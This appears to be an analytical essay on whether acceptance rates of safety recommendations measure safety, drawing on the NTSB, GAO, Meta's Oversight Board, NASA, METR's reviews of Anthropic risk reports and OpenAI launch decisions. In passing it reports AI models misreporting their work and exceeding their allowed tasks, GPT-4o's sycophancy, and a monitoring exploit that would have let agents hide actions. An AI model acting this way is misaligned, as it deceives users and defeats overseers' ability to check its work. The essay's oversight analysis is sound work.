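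GAO decides the status of its own recommendations after following up with the agency. It counts a recommendation as implemented if the agency's actions satisfy its intent, so a solution different from the one recommended can also count. If the agency has not satisfied the intent but time or circumstances have made the recommendation invalid, GAO marks it "Closed – not implemented", a status it uses in a review of federal performance management (GAO, 2025).

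| | NTSB | GAO |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides the status | Its board members, after staff evaluate the reply | GAO |
| Can a different solution count? | Yes, as acceptable alternate action | Yes, if it satisfies the intent |
| Recommendations in the main rate | All since 1967 | Those issued five years earlier |
| Latest rate | 82% | 77% |

The five-point gap is very weak evidence that transport bodies are more receptive than federal agencies. The NTSB's total includes recommendations that have had more than 50 years to succeed and others only a few weeks old, while GAO's rate covers recommendations from a single year.

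In both systems, the adviser decides whether the recipient has done enough. That prevents the recipient from grading itself, but the adviser also has a stake in the result. GAO presents its implementation rate as a measure of its own performance, and a high rate helps the NTSB show that its work matters, so both have some reason to be generous in borderline cases. The NTSB's 197 unresolved disagreements suggest that this incentive hasn't stopped it from recording failures.

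### Meta and its Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board appears to have the longest record of this kind at a technology company. The Board is a group of outside experts who review Meta's decisions about posts on its social networks. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on whether a particular post stays up, but it only has to respond publicly to the Board's recommendations about its wider policies.

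In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Board members Yoshino and Lemos (2026) put the total at more than 300 recommendations. By the Board's count, Meta has adopted roughly 75% of them in whole or in part. This count excludes the Board's more than 200 binding rulings.

Meta and the Board classify the same recommendations differently. Meta's replies fall into five categories, which mostly describe what it intends to do: implementing in full, implementing in part, assessing feasibility, work Meta already does, and no further action. The Board later makes its own assessment, relying heavily on published evidence. It distinguishes between changes that Meta has demonstrated publicly, fully or partly, changes on which Meta has only reported progress, changes that Meta says it has made without publishing proof, and recommendations that Meta declined, left out of its reply or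 reframed.

Suppose the Board recommends that Meta tell users whenever software, rather than a person, removed their post. Meta replies that it already does this, so it sees nothing left to do. The Board would treat the claim as unproven until Meta published evidence for it. If the recipient was already complying, the NTSB would use the status "Reconsidered", which counts as neither a success nor a failure. The same reply could therefore raise the adoption rate, lower it or be excluded from it, depending on the system.

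These differences are larger than the one between OpenAI's and METR's counts for gpt-oss. They also reflect the fact that the Board often can't see inside Meta's systems. Meta may have made a change but have a good reason to keep the proof private, such as not helping people evade its rules. The Board will undercount such changes if it requires published evidence, but it could overcount changes if it relies on Meta's word.

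The 75% figure combines full and partial adoption. If partial adoption earned half credit, the rate could be anywhere from 37.5%, if all those recommendations were only partly adopted, to 75%, if all were fully adopted. Yoshino and Lemos also don't say whether "adopted" includes work still in progress. Both belong to the Board and are urging AI companies to set up similar bodies, so they have an interest in presenting its record favourably, though they describe it as "far from perfect".

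### The shuttle's return to flight

NASA's recovery from the Columbia accident shows what can happen when a separate group checks the work and management still makes the final decision. On 1 February 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its seven astronauts. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and damaged the heat protection on the left wing. The investigating board made 29 recommendations, 15 of which it wanted NASA to complete before another shuttle flew.

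NASA asked an outside panel, the Return to Flight Task Group, to assess its response. The group's final report, from August 2005, concluded that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations. The other three were:

- eliminating the debris that broke off the fuel tank
- making the shuttle better able to withstand debris
- giving astronauts a way to inspect and repair damage to the heat protection in orbit.

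The implementation rate was 80%, but all three unmet recommendations dealt directly with the kind of damage that destroyed Columbia. Foam could still come off the tank, the shuttle was still vulnerable to it, and the crew had no fully proven way to repair the damage. The rate would have been the same if NASA had solved those problems and left three administrative recommendations unmet.

The task group wrote that these recommendations had proved too challenging for NASA to comply with fully, but that NASA had made substantial progress on them. For instance, the astronauts could now examine the heat shield in orbit, though the repair methods were still experimental. The group did not conclude that the shuttle was unsafe. Its role was to judge NASA's response rather than authorise the launch, so NASA could decide that the remaining risk was acceptable.

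Discovery launched on 26 July 2005, and a large piece of foam came off its tank. The foam did not seriously damage the shuttle, and the crew returned safely, but NASA did not fly another shuttle mission until July 2006. The foam loss showed that the danger described in the first unmet recommendation still existed, although one flight can't show whether the decision to launch was reasonable given what NASA knew beforehand.

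Seven members of the task group added a separate statement to the final report. They criticised NASA's leadership and found its engineering work insufficiently rigorous. In their view, poor leadership had made the return to flight longer, more expensive and more complicated than necessary. These criticisms would not have changed the count of 12 out of 15. An organisation can complete a recommendation while keeping the habits that made it necessary. People who watched the work for two years may notice this even if a list of each recommendation's status doesn't show it.

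### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

No AI company's follow-up record is as long as those of the NTSB or GAO, but METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports let readers trace some recommendations part of the way. In these reports, Anthropic argues that the risk of catastrophe from its Claude models is very low. METR reads drafts and confidential material, lists its disagreements and recommends improvements.

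The first of these was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The risk report assessed whether Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 might take harmful actions on their own that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR agreed with the report that the risk was very low. Anthropic sent METR a draft on 20 August, and the published review covers the version METR received on 26 October.

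An earlier draft of the review contained 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version contains 9 minor and 3 significant ones. The total fell from 23 to 12, but some of the 12 were new, so METR dropped more than 48% of the original issues (11 of 23). If three were new, for example, it dropped 14, or 61%. METR also raised some points in conversation or other messages, and neither total reflects the changes Anthropic made in response.

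Readers can follow one recommendation from start to finish. Anthropic had removed confidential details about how its models' capabilities compared, and METR recommended that it summarise what was missing. The final public report states that Anthropic gave METR an estimate of the increase in computing power behind Opus 4, and describes some differences between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. METR saw the change before publishing its review, so the recommendation was implemented and verified.

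METR also recommended that Anthropic avoid unnecessary training pressure on the reasoning its models write out before answering. Anthropic had so far only suggested steps in this direction for future models, which METR called "promising." In the NTSB's system, this would be an open recommendation with an acceptable response.

METR also gave Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm. Anthropic first indicated that the training pressure on the model's written reasoning had been negligible. When METR asked for more detail, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. If METR had accepted the first answer, the mistake might have remained.

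METR planned to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers to the list, but had spoken to only one by the time of publication. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies in that interview. It could not directly verify the estimates of computing power it received. Because METR can't publish Anthropic's answers, the public knows that Anthropic completed the list but not which assumptions it confirmed.

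### Reviewing changes before they appear

In March 2026, METR (2026) published two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage report for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. One covered the version dated 11 February and the other a revised version that METR received on 3 March. METR expected the public report to change to match the revised version in content, though perhaps not word for word, and promised another review if the public version contained other changes that affected its opinion. Its recommendations included a deeper investigation of whether the model recognises when it is being tested, which is far more work than correcting a report's text.

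METR used the same arrangement for its May review of Anthropic's report on whether Opus 4.6 could automate research. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines a survey that was Anthropic's main evidence. The company had asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%.

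Five of the 16 did not choose "unlikely" at first. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But Anthropic told METR privately that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person had clearly been answering something else, and it counted the missing answer as a no.

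METR proposed a more accurate summary, in which 15 participants put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer. The correction is small, and METR did not think it affected the report's main conclusion. Counting a recommendation as accepted because management never replied would be a similar error. The error in the summary came to light only because METR could ask about individual answers, which the published total did not show.

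METR began this review on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and delivered two versions on 27 April. The original version lists the miscounted answer as a significant issue. The updated version leaves it out because METR expected Anthropic to correct the report. The updated version also leaves out a minor issue about the word "modest", which was in the survey question but missing from Anthropic's description of the question.

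Removing an issue because a correction is coming treats a promised fix as a completed one. METR limits the risk of misleading readers by recommending the original version and listing both removed issues in an appendix to the updated one. Still, someone who read only the updated version's main findings would see that METR had no issues with how Anthropic presented the evidence, and might assume that Anthropic had already fixed the text. METR wrote both versions before the expected changes, so confirming the fix requires comparing the survey passage in Anthropic's current public report with METR's proposed summary.

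METR's other recommendations will take longer to check because they concern the next survey, so a correction to the existing report can't satisfy them. METR asked Anthropic to add an answer option such as "very unlikely" (a chance below 1%), survey more people, use more neutral wording, and explain how much access participants had had to the model. METR's review doesn't give an owner, a deadline or Anthropic's reply for any of these.

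METR learned the wording of this survey from Anthropic in private correspondence. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review but let METR publish it without removing anything. In future, METR wants Anthropic to be able to remove only sensitive information. If Anthropic retains its veto and keeps the questions in its next survey private, METR will have to see the questions and get Anthropic's permission to report on them before readers can learn whether Anthropic adopted the new answer options.

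## What a count of accepted recommendations says about safety

If Anthropic adds an answer such as "very unlikely" to its next survey, METR can mark that recommendation as implemented and verified. The survey will then show more clearly what employees think the model can do. But the change will reduce risk only if someone at Anthropic makes a different decision because of the answers. Similarly, implementing most other recommendations does not by itself reduce risk.

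### From advice to reduced risk

A recommendation makes people safer only if four conditions hold. The table applies them to the monitoring that links conversations from the same account.

| Condition | How it could fail | What would reveal the failure |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser found an important risk | Most attackers spread a request over several accounts, not several conversations | Records of real misuse |
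| The recommendation would reduce that risk | The monitoring raises an alert, but nobody has the authority to suspend the account | A trial that follows an alert to the end |
| Someone implemented it | Engineers built it only for paying customers | A check of the finished product |
| It worked without creating another risk | False alarms take up the reviewers' time, and they miss a more dangerous user | Records of harm and near misses over the following months |

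An acceptance rate doesn't directly measure any of these, and an implementation rate measures only the third. Neither rate shows whether the adviser was worried about the right danger or whether the finished safeguard stops anyone.

A recommendation reduces the risk only if all four conditions hold, so their probabilities multiply. If each has an 80% chance of holding when the earlier ones do, a recommendation reduces the risk about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Implementing every recommendation would raise this only to 51% (0.8³), because the other three conditions would still have to hold.

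A count of accepted recommendations leaves out dangers that no adviser noticed. Suppose a company faces ten equally serious dangers and its advisers find six. Even if management accepted every recommendation and every safeguard worked perfectly, 40% of the risk would remain.

Knowing whether a finished safeguard works is especially hard in AI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) write in *International AI Safety Report* that the effectiveness of current measures is often uncertain, partly because companies develop and release models too quickly for realistic testing. They report that sophisticated attackers given ten tries can bypass models' safeguards about half the time. If every try had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 7%, so someone who checked the safeguard with a single attack would probably conclude that it worked.

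### Two companies with opposite records

Suppose advisers give the same 20 recommendations to two companies. One recommendation accounts for 70% of the possible risk reduction, and the other 19 share the remaining 30% equally, or about 1.6% each. Company A accepts the 19 small ones and rejects the large one. Company B accepts the large one and nine of the small ones. Both companies implement everything they accept, and all of it works.

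| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 19 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Acceptance rate | 95% | 50% |
| Share of possible risk reduction | 30% | 84% |

Company A has almost twice the acceptance rate but little more than a third of the benefit. If it had refused a small recommendation instead of the large one, its acceptance rate would still be 95%, but it would have achieved 98% of the possible risk reduction. Accepting the large recommendation in place of a small one always adds about 68 percentage points, as much as accepting 43 more small ones.

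The acceptance rate would be a fair estimate of the benefit if management's choices were unrelated to how much each recommendation mattered. A company that picked ten of the 20 at random would get 50% of the risk reduction on average. But management rarely chooses at random. Management may prefer urgent recommendations, as OpenAI seems to have done with gpt-oss, and the rate then understates the benefit. If the most valuable recommendations also tend to delay a release, management may avoid them, and the rate will overstate the benefit.

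The comparison also depends on the 70% figure, which is invented. The next table shows the same companies making the same choices, but with different shares for the largest recommendation.

| Share carried by the largest recommendation | Company A's risk reduction | Company B's risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (all equal) | 95% | 50% |
| 20% | 80% | 58% |
| 35% | 65% | 66% |
| 70% | 30% | 84% |

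Company B does better once the share passes about 34%, but advisers rarely know the share in advance. They would have to estimate the likelihood of a harm that may never have happened, and how much of that harm an unbuilt safeguard would prevent. Two competent advisers could easily estimate the share at 20% and 50%, and so disagree about which company was safer.

Even a good estimate of a recommendation's value may not hold, because that value can depend on which others the company adopts. Bengio and colleagues describe how developers layer safeguards so that one can stop what another misses. Suppose a company installs two filters, each of which would stop 90% of attacks on its own. Out of 100 attacks, the first filter stops 90. The second, which would also have stopped 90 on its own, stops nine of the remaining ten if the filters fail independently, and none if they miss the same attacks.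 Other recommendations are worth little unless the company adopts them together, such as installing an alarm and assigning a team to respond to it.

### What a high rate is evidence for

A fact supports one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first than the second. The ratio of those two chances, the *likelihood ratio*, measures how strong the support is:

odds after seeing the fact = odds before × likelihood ratio

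If management accepts more than 90% of safety recommendations, it may be receptive to safety advice, or it may be resistant while its advisers ask for very little, perhaps because of selection or dilution. Suppose a rate this high occurs in 60% of years at companies with receptive management, and in 50% of years at companies with resistant management and undemanding advisers. The likelihood ratio is then 1.2, so someone who thought the two explanations equally likely should raise the probability of receptive management only from 50% to about 55%.

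The acceptance rate is much stronger evidence if readers know that the advisers are demanding. If a resistant management would accept more than 90% of such advisers' recommendations in only 5% of years, the likelihood ratio is 12, and the chance that management is receptive rises to 92%.

Reading the recommendations themselves can be just as informative. Suppose a company with undemanding advisers publishes its list, and the accepted recommendations include a three-month delay to a release. If management accepts such a delay in 30% of high-rate years when it is receptive and 2% when it is resistant, the acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 15. Together with the high rate, it brings the chance of receptive management to about 95%. These percentages are also invented, but the first is probably higher than the second in practice, since a resistant management would more readily agree to 20 extra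 tests than give up three months of sales.

### Why a low rate may not mean resistance

Management may reject a recommendation because it is wrong. For example, an adviser might propose blocking all questions about viruses, which would keep vaccine researchers from using the model and do little to stop an attacker who can find the same facts in a textbook. A company that refused would be making a sensible decision, but the refusal would lower its acceptance rate.

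Some recommendations are redundant. If three advisers separately ask for monitoring that engineers are already building, management might decline all three. Other recommendations contradict each other, as two of those on ProtocolQA may have done, so management can't accept them all even if it wants to.

A low acceptance rate, like a high one, is weak evidence because it has more than one plausible explanation. If a low rate occurs in 50% of the years when management dismisses good advice and 40% of the years when it gets poor advice, the likelihood ratio is only 1.25. Refusals are still easier to investigate than recommendations nobody made, because each refusal leaves a proposal on record. A specialist who doesn't know how management replied can then judge whether the proposal was good.

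This argument does not excuse every refusal. A company that rejects most of its advisers' proposals as mistaken either has chosen poor advisers or is ignoring good ones. If it keeps reappointing the same people, it is hard to believe that they are poor advisers.

### When a count is informative

When the adviser and the mix of advice stay the same, a fall in the acceptance rate is informative if it is too large to be chance. Suppose a team submits 40 recommendations a year, and management accepts 30 in the first year and 18 in the second. If management's attitude hadn't changed, the probability of a difference at least this large would be about 0.6%. If management accepted 26 in the second year instead, that probability would be about 33%, so the fall from 75% to 65% would be very weak evidence of a change in attitude. Both probabilities would be higher if the decisions were linked, as some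 of those on gpt-oss probably were.

Giving several companies the same fixed list is another way to rule out differences in the advice. If an outside body sends the same 20 recommendations to five companies, and four of them accept about 15 while the fifth accepts three, the advisers' caution can't explain the gap. The fifth company may have a different kind of product, or may have already made most of the changes, but someone can check whether either is true.

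A high overall acceptance rate can hide repeated refusal of one kind of recommendation. Suppose management accepts 36 of 40 recommendations (90%), and the four it refuses are the only four that would have delayed a release. If it had picked its four refusals at random, the chance of picking exactly those four would be about 1 in 91,000. The pattern is very strong evidence that management treats recommendations to delay a release differently from others, though all four delays could still have been unnecessary.

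### Studies of what happened afterwards

The most direct way to find out whether recommendations improve safety is to measure whether they reduce the accidents they were meant to prevent. A well-studied example is the checklist that the World Health Organization recommends for surgery. The surgical team goes through its 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity and counting the sponges, at three points during an operation.

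*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients before and after eight hospitals around the world introduced a surgical safety checklist. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and the complication rate from 11% to 7%. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) made the same comparison for more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, and neither change was statistically significant.

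Both groups of hospitals would appear in a count of recommendations as having implemented the checklist. The difference in their results could have several causes. The eight hospitals had volunteered for a study, and their staff knew that researchers were watching, which may have made them more careful in general. The Ontario hospitals started with lower death rates, and some staff may have ticked the boxes without having the conversations. A simple before-and-after comparison also can't separate the checklist's effect from the effect of anything else that improved at the same time.

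Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015) reduced that last problem in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*. Surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals started using the checklist one after another in random order, so the researchers could compare departments that had started with others that had not. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% and deaths from 1.6% to 1%, though the fall in deaths could have been due to chance. On balance, the checklist probably helps when teams use it properly, but a record that a hospital has adopted it is a poor guide to how much it helps.

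These studies test a single recommendation. Showing that a high implementation rate leads to fewer accidents would be harder, because well-run and well-funded hospitals probably carry out more recommendations and also have fewer accidents for other reasons. A hospital may receive many recommendations after an unusually bad year, implement them, and then return to its normal accident rate, as it would have done without them. Hospitals with good safety habits may report more of their mistakes and so appear more dangerous.

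In aviation, fatal accidents are too rare for most comparisons of this kind. Suppose a group of airlines would normally have four fatal accidents in ten years, and has two in the ten years after implementing a set of recommendations. Even if the risk hadn't changed, there would be a 24% chance of two or fewer. Researchers could count near misses, which are more common, but the count would depend on pilots' willingness to report them.

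None of this is direct evidence that organisations with higher adoption rates are safer. Researchers studying AI companies would face the same confounding, as well as products and attackers that change within months. They may do best to copy the Norwegian design, by introducing a safeguard to randomly chosen groups of users at different times and comparing how often people misuse the model.

### The GPT-4o update

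A count of accepted recommendations can leave out a lot. For example, an acceptance rate based on public records would omit three decisions at OpenAI, because no published account of them documents a formal recommendation that management accepted or refused.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, but it also fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the automated evaluations before the launch generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers, who talk to each new model, thought that it "felt" slightly off.

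OpenAI decided to launch because of the users' reactions, and later described this as "the wrong call." It completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night staff changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI refers to the testers' doubts as "subjective flags" and doesn't report that anyone recommended a delay. None of the testers explicitly flagged the danger, which was sycophancy. Some were more concerned about the model's tone and style, and OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation for sycophancy. If the testers had recommended a different tone, management could have accepted and engineers could have made the change, but the model might still have encouraged an angry user to do something rash.

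Changes that look good separately can also cause harm together. OpenAI thought that several training changes, each of which had seemed beneficial, may have combined to produce the sycophancy. One rewarded the model based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. If advisers had recommended these changes one by one, each could have passed its own test and counted as a success.

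This case is well known because the instincts of OpenAI's testers turned out to be right, so it doesn't show that OpenAI should always follow them. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If testers had also felt uneasy about three harmless updates, their doubts would deserve less weight than this launch suggests.

After the rollback, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the evidence was qualitative and user tests looked good. This commitment gives testers' doubts much more weight, and if the company keeps it, it could matter more than dozens of accepted recommendations.

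### ChatGPT's adult mode

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. That month, the company set up a council of researchers and clinicians to advise it on users' mental health. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes the council's role as advising and asking questions, and adds that "we remain responsible for the decisions we make."

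In January 2026, OpenAI told the council about its progress on the feature. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, the members unanimously objected. They argued that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways past the age checks. OpenAI was still preparing the feature after the meeting. A spokesperson said the feature would produce text but no explicit images, audio or video, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.

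OpenAI then postponed the launch. It said in a statement, quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*, that it wanted to focus on work that was a higher priority for more users, and that "getting the experience right will take more time." In late March it put the feature on hold indefinitely. Inquirer's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) reports that the company wanted to do long-term research on sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachment before deciding. The feature still had no launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

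It is unclear whether the council made a recommendation. The Decoder says in one sentence that members "voted" against the feature and in another that they "pushed back" during a briefing. A vote would be fairly close to a formal recommendation, but objections at a briefing might never have been recorded as one. If the council did recommend cancelling the feature, whether that recommendation counts as accepted depends on the date of the count. Management had not accepted it at the end of January, but by the end of March it had put the feature on hold, which was more or less what the council wanted, although the feature could still come back.

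The council may have influenced the decision, since OpenAI's planned research on emotional attachment matches one of the council's concerns, but OpenAI was also under other pressures. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) describes opposition from staff and investors as well as advisers. According to the Financial Times report that Inquirer relays, investors thought the risk to the company's reputation was too great for the likely profit. OpenAI was also dropping side projects and announced the end of its Sora video app that same week. It might have shelved the feature even if the council had approved of it, so the outcome is only weak evidence that management listened to its advisers.

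Shelving the feature removed whatever danger it would have added to ChatGPT. The total effect on users is harder to know, because some may have gone to other erotic chatbots with weaker age checks, and nobody can compare them with the users of a product that never launched.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra looks more like putting safety first. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026 but announced on 28 September that it would not. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in some internal tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and that it tended to go beyond the tasks it was allowed to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

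The reports don't describe a recommendation to stop the release. Jain's team may have made one, Jain may have taken part in the decision directly, or executives may have agreed to stop the release as soon as they saw the results. The case therefore can't count as an accepted release-blocking recommendation, even though it had the same effect.

OpenAI's cancellation of the GPT-6.1 Astra launch is better evidence of management's willingness to act than a long list of accepted edits would be. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that OpenAI cancelled the launch a day before its annual developer conference, and that large developers rarely shelve a model on safety grounds. Managers who cared only about sales would have been less likely to cancel, but they might still have had commercial reasons to do so. Customers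 don't want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, and OpenAI was already under scrutiny for the attack on Hugging Face.

Whether the delay made anyone safer depends partly on the model that followed it. On 17 November, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes the earlier cancellation as a way to establish stronger safeguards. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the results OpenAI published with the new model. On most tests of whether it behaves as intended, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale. But both it and GPT-6.2 Sol, a second model that OpenAI assessed with it, were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

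Jain had faulted GPT-6.1 on two points, one of which was accurate reporting. The new model may report much more accurately than the shelved GPT-6.1 and still be worse than GPT-6 Astra. The Free Press Journal reports that GPT-6.1 did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but doesn't identify them. Outsiders would need the results of those evaluations for all three versions to find out how far OpenAI fixed the problem during the delay.

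## Records that are harder to distort

An acceptance rate is easier to trust if someone can trace each recommendation from its first draft to the finished work. A company could keep a register for this, with one entry per recommendation and a field for each stage at which the count can go wrong. Staff could add dated corrections to a field but never overwrite it.

The table shows an invented entry for the monitoring that links conversations.

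| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| First draft | 3 February: Before release, build monitoring that links conversations from the same account, and suspend every account it flags until someone has reviewed it |
| Final text | 20 February: Before release, build monitoring that links conversations from the same account, and review every account it flags within a day. Reason for the change: in a trial, automatic suspension locked out 30 legitimate users for each attacker |
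| Risk addressed | A user gets help with a dangerous laboratory procedure by spreading the request over several conversations |
| Urgency | 20 February: High, in the tester's judgement |
| Decision and reasons | 6 March, head of product: accepted for paid accounts. Refused for free accounts until autumn, because the company lacks the computing power to monitor them sooner |
| Deadline | 31 May for paid accounts, 30 September for free ones |
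| Evidence | 28 May: the monitoring flagged 46 of 50 split requests from paid accounts. Nobody has tested free accounts |
| Verifier | A tester from another team, who wrote the 50 requests and kept them from the engineers |

A count on 1 June would record one acceptance, or perhaps half an acceptance. The entry also shows that anyone with a free account can still use the trick for about four months after the June release.

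### What each field exposes

Comparing the *first draft* with the *final text* shows whether a recommendation was weakened. In this example, the final text omits the automatic suspension, and a reader can judge whether the trial was a good enough reason. Usually only the final text is available. In its report on the Hugging Face attack, METR (2026) discloses that it made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI. All of those edits may have been improvements, but readers can't compare the two versions. Advisers could get around the first-draft field by discussing an idea in person and writing it down only once it is mild enough. They could also start with an extreme demand so that the final text looks like a sensible compromise.

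The final text also determines what counts as one recommendation, so nobody can split or merge entries after seeing the reply. Vague wording can still distort the count, because almost any product would satisfy a request for "appropriate monitoring".

Recording the *risk addressed* lets readers check whether a substitute deals with the same risk. Over a year, they may also be able to tell whether some risks are being left out. If testers keep finding cyber risks but no entry mentions one, someone is probably filtering them out. A narrow description of the risk can make unfinished work look complete, as it would have if the entry had mentioned only paying users.

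Recording urgency before management replies prevents anyone from later rating a recommendation as minor because management refused it. Dated urgency labels would also have helped explain why OpenAI's total of high-urgency recommendations for gpt-oss is hard to reconcile with METR's. But advisers can still mark everything as urgent, and managers can signal that they dislike high ratings, so a sudden rise or fall in the share of high ratings is worth investigating.

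The *decision and reasons* field shows when management has accepted only part of a recommendation or has not responded, provided that management has to answer every part. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations of the three researchers it dismissed in October, but the statement that Financial Express printed did not address their request to suspend some models' development. A register would have required a separate answer to that request. Managers can still fill the field with stock phrases such as "limited resources". Asking them what would change their decision makes this harder, because someone can check an answer such as "more computing power in September".

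The *deadline* reveals delays, as long as the old date stays visible when management sets a new one. Management can game it most easily by choosing a distant date at the start, so advisers should also record the date they wanted.

*Evidence* shows when someone has counted a promise or announcement as work. Engineers could game it by choosing an easy test or tuning the monitoring to catch the 50 test requests, so the tester in the example kept those requests secret.

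The *verifier* field shows when a company has assessed its own work. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a case where it would have been useful. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined OpenAI's monitoring system last summer and found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. In a register, the evidence field would contain OpenAI's report and the verifier field would be empty. A company could also name a friendly colleague who was given only an afternoon for the check, so the entry should record who chose the verifier and how long the check took.

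### Measures to read beside the rate

A register omits advice that nobody wrote down, and its acceptance rate can be misleading even when people fill in the register honestly. In the invented example below, the acceptance rate rises while most other indicators get worse.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations accepted | 32 of 40 (80%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| High-urgency recommendations refused | 3 of 12 | 3 of 4 |
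| Release-blocking recommendations overruled | 2 of 5 | 1 of 1 |
| Median time to completion | 70 days | 160 days |
| Findings that repeat an earlier one | 2 | 7 |
| Safety staff who report withholding advice | 6 of 50 | 19 of 50 |

Management refuses as many high-urgency recommendations as before, but advisers now submit only a third as many. The reasons for these refusals matter more than the totals. Three refusals would be reassuring if another safeguard already covered the danger, but not if the reason was the launch date.

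Recommendations to block a release are usually too few for a percentage to be informative. Listing each one, with the name of anyone who overruled it, is better. A year with none overruled is good news only if advisers made at least one such recommendation.

Time to completion can look too short if it leaves out unfinished work. Suppose management accepts ten recommendations. Staff finish six of them after 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 days, and four are still open after 200 days. The median for the six finished ones is 55 days, but the median for all ten is 75 days, because the open ones will all take more than 200 days. Easy recommendations also take less time, so completion times should be compared between recommendations of the same kind.

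A repeated finding suggests that an earlier fix failed, covered too little or never happened. It could also mean that testers have got better at finding the problem, so someone has to check the earlier entry before blaming the engineers. Renaming the problem would hide the repetition, which is another reason to record the risk in plain words.

Of these measures, only anonymous reports can directly reveal withheld advice. A survey could ask safety staff whether they had held back a recommendation in the past year, what kind it was and why. Staff may doubt that the survey is anonymous, especially in a team of five or at a company that has recently dismissed outspoken colleagues. An outside body could reduce this doubt by collecting the answers and publishing only totals.

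Survey researchers also use a method called randomised response. Each person privately flips a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads and tells the truth if it lands tails, so no single "yes" gives anyone away. If *y* is the share who answer "yes", the estimated share who withheld advice is

2*y* − 1

With 31 "yes" answers from 50 people, the estimate is 24%, but the coin adds so much noise that the 95% range runs from zero to about half. The method protects respondents well, but it suits surveys of several companies better than surveys of a single safety team.

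### Pay, rankings and Goodhart's law

*Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure used as a target tends to lose its value as a measure. It is the main argument against paying managers according to the acceptance rate.

Suppose management has accepted 30 of 40 recommendations and will earn a bonus if the acceptance rate reaches 80%. It could accept two more, which might delay a release. Or it could earn the same bonus by persuading the advisers, in a few conversations, to withdraw three of the ten it refused, which would raise the rate to 81% (30 of 37). If the advisers' pay also depends on the rate, they have no financial reason to resist.

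There is also a reasonable case for tying managers' pay to a safety target. If their bonuses already depend on launches and revenue, leaving safety out favors those goals over safety. Even a crude target might do some good at a company that ignores nearly all advice, because managers could make many useful changes before gaming the target became easier than making real improvements. A register also makes gaming riskier, since an auditor could see that three refused entries were changed to "withdrawn" in the week before the bonus.

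These arguments depend on whether someone outside the bonus scheme can see withheld and weakened recommendations. If nobody can, it is safer not to tie anyone's pay to the adoption rate. Advisers' pay should never depend on it. A company that wants a financial incentive could reward managers for answering every recommendation on time and with reasons. Managers could still write poor reasons, but they would gain nothing by getting advisers to ask for less.

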